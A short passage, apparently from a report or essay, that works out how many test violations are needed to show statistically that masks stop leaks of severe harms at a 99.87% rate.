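The test also has to be large. In the earlier example, masking leaked 12 of 50 violations, or 24%. With 50 violations, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and reducing it to under 3 points takes about 1,000 violations. For severe harms, researchers would need about 2,400 detected violations without a single leak to show with 95% confidence that masks meet the 99.87% requirement calculated above.
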